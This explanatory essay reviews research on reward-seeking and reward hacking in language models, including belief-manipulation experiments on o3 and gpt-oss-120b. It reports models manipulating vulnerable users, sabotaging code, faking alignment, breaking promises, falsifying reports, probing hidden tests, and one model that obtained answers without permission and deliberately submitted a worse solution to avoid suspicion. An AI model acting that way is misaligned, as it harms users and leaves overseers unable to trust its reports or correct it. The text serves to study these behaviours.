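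A person who treated Mateo like this would be taking advantage of his gullibility. The model may have learned only that certain replies get high ratings when certain words appear in a user's history. The word "gullible" would then work like the lamp in the guarded room that showed whether the exit earned a reward, and the model would need one habit for each kind of history. In further experiments where half the users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues found signs that a model can also learn to target users by arbitrary traits. This strongly suggests that a cue is enough, since the model could connect an arbitrary trait with vulnerability only through the ratings.

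The model may still have used more than particular words when the history did contain meaningful clues. Its earlier training text described gullible people, so reward might have linked harmful replies to an existing concept of someone who is easy to influence. An experimenter could test this by describing a user in ways that never came up in reward training, such as someone who has lost money to three telephone scams. A model that had learned only particular words would probably give this user good advice, while one that represented vulnerability might give harmful advice the first time it received such a description. Good scores on theory-of-mind questions would not show which of these the model had learned.

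Williams and colleagues also let their trained models write reasoning that users could not see. Some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models produced distorted arguments that the rewarded reply was good for the user. If reward shapes a model's explanations as well as its behaviour, its stated reasons are poor evidence of its aims, whether they suggest good intent or manipulation.

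The users were simulated, so the study provides no estimate of how often this would happen with real ones. It also covered only short exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried training the models on exchanges of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful.

### Cheating with and without permission

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a study by Anthropic, shows more directly that the effect of a reward depends on what the model already associates with the rewarded act. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with a signal that the grader counted as success.

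The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, pretended to share its developers' goals, and sometimes tried to sabotage code when working as a programming assistant. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but it continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted on its own.

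MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. Their explanation is that the model learned from human writing to associate forbidden cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding the cheating also strengthens the rest. When cheating is allowed, that association no longer applies, just as bluffing at poker does not make someone more likely to lie to friends.

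This result is a problem for the view that a list of actions and rewards explains what a learner becomes, because the models differed even though the cheating and the scores were much the same in both cases. A defender of the deflationary view can correctly reply that the prompt is part of the situation, so the two histories were not identical. But this reply works only if the defender takes into account how the model interpreted the prompt.

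Learned cheating does not always spread so widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated readily, but did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests unrelated to cheating or grading. However, it would do things it normally refused to do if the researchers said it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. In this model, the misconduct seems to have depended on signs of a grader. The two studies used different models and training, so several things could explain the difference.

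Good behaviour can also generalise beyond what was trained. OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's wellbeing. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model then improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas including deception and reward hacking.

### The same score for different motives

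In all of these studies, researchers had to infer a model's motives from its behaviour. The *behavioural selection model*, which the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, explains why this is difficult. Training selects motives only through the behaviour they cause. If two motives lead to the same behaviour in every training task, they receive the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other.

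Of three models that write correct programs, one could aim to solve the user's problem, another to get the grader's approval, and the third to get approval so that its developers won't modify it. As long as the grader approves only correct programs, all three score the same. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural possibility because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means, and that the same assumptions also make a variety of related goals plausible.

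Cheating does not reveal the motive either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people confuse reward hacking with reward-seeking and gives examples of all four combinations:

| | Does not reason about reward | Works out what will earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Simply solves the programming task | Could fake the test results, but expects a grader to notice and so does the task |
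| Cheats | The boat that circled to collect points | Decides that faking the results will score higher, and fakes them |

The top-right case is the most worrying for developers, because the model behaves well only when it predicts that a grader would catch misbehaviour. A tester who looked only at the programs it writes would see nothing wrong.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To tell these models apart, researchers need a situation in which the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants another. Describing such a conflict in a prompt works badly, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 did so in one trial and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness has already influenced the results of other evaluations.

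In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs before testing it. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of programming and another party prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, and a second copy to predict documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference.

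Suppose the style in question is using double quotation marks instead of single ones. The measure is

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants double and the other party wants single − rate of double quotes when the grader wants single and the other party wants double

If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either party's preferences would have a gap of 0, and one that followed the other party's preferences would have a negative gap.

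The documents had to describe a second party's preference as well, because in early experiments, when Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, models applied it to everyone. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers also avoided describing any AI system that acted on the preferences, because the model could have copied it.

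The study applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that contained no safety training. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The choices concerned quotation marks, error handling and two ways of building a list. Testing every pair of parties in both directions required 36 trained copies of each version.

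Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late versions, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The rise was clear on short programming problems but weaker and less certain on some of the longer tasks.

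### Keeping a promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, since using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the work only by using that tool. Half of the model's copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other half had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

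| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A gap in percentage points can be misleading when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%, because the rate has little room to move. For the programming styles, the researchers therefore mainly compared *log-odds*, the logarithm of a rate divided by 1 minus that rate. On that scale, the gaps in the table are about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late version. Changing the belief about the grader thus roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by almost 70.

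The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so these figures do not mean that the documents taught it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed that rate, while the belief that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version in a second task, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

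### Checking the measure on known cases

Nobody knew in advance whom o3 had learned to please, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had not learned its preference very thoroughly, which is plausible, but the check was still only a partial success.

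They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reward on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. The average gap in the choice between the two ways of building a list rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that the training had affected Kimi less. The documents also described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

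The version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat by editing tests seems to have acquired a more general tendency to do what graders reward, rather than just a narrow habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a narrow habit, which always marks difficult tests to be skipped and never thinks about the grader. Learning what a grader rewards should not change how such a model builds a list. It did change how the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b built one, although none of the documents mentioned the trick it had learned.

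### Why changing a belief is a better test

The method resembles experiments in which psychologists changed what a rat's lever did. A model learns from the documents that a different action will now earn the grader's approval, and the researchers check whether it switches to that action. The model has never been rewarded for acting on this information, so its past rewards can't directly explain a switch. Ordinary observation can't provide this evidence, because a model whose goal is approval and one whose goal is to help the user behave alike until the grader approves of something different from what the user wants. The method also doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasons, which training may have distorted.

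o3's beliefs about the grader affected its use of quotation marks, error handling, lists, promises and reports. A single internal state for what the grader rewards would explain all of these effects, much as one state for "being watched" would explain why a bird protects its food in several ways. o3 may instead have learned to follow clues about scoring out of habit, since it had probably come across many tasks with such clues during training. But it would be surprising if it had learned a separate habit for each effect.

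Another model provides some direct evidence of such a state. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers altered the model's activity to counteract its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Defenders of the representational view ask for this kind of experiment.

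The grader gap tests what a model believes about its actions more thoroughly than it tests what the model values. Replicating the spoiled-food experiment would also require making approval worthless, perhaps by convincing the model that nobody would ever use its scores, and checking whether it still sought them. The current measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval only to avoid modification, which should then stop, from one that wants approval for its own sake, which might continue.

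The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that the researchers did not check. When the method finds no gap, it is hard to know whether the model is indifferent to graders or just failed to learn the documents' content. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the only attempt so far to repeat the result elsewhere, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. It found no such effect, which could have either explanation.

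### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If several motives can earn the same reward, the variety of a language model's training tasks may help determine which one it acquires. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking competes with habits that earn reward but are not aimed at it.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training tasks. If they are all of one kind, all 10,000 can reinforce a habit that works on that kind. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds that each need a different habit, only 100 tasks can reinforce each habit. But the strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it can succeed on every kind, so all 10,000 tasks may still reinforce it, assuming that what the network learns about graders in one kind of task carries over to the others.

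In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety is needed, and this threshold is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test claims they have so far mostly argued about.

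Varied training is the usual fix when a model learns the wrong goal, and it worked for the CoinRun agents, but it is also predicted to favour reward-seeking. Adding new kinds of task does not penalise a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards. Only tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the developer intended could separate this model from one that pursues the intended goal, and on those tasks training would favour the reward-seeker.

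### How often models aim at the grader

Recent figures for cheating and reward-seeking measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a single rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. Using its standard test setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. For instance, the model submitted partial work designed to reveal the contents of a task's hidden tests.

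Højmark and colleagues gave two of the o3 versions a set of tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of attempts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The second figure is higher, so some of these actions came without explicit reasoning about a grader. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. Rates on ordinary tasks are probably much lower. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, in cases where the prompt did not mention grading.

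The clearest sign of an intention to mislead comes from a case Anthropic reported in April 2026. A Claude Mythos model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. The stated reason alone would be weak evidence, but a worse answer lowers the task score, so it is hard to see what the model gained except a smaller risk of being noticed. This could be a habit if earlier training had penalised suspiciously good answers. Otherwise, the simplest explanation is that the model represented what a person checking its work would think and acted to avoid suspicion.
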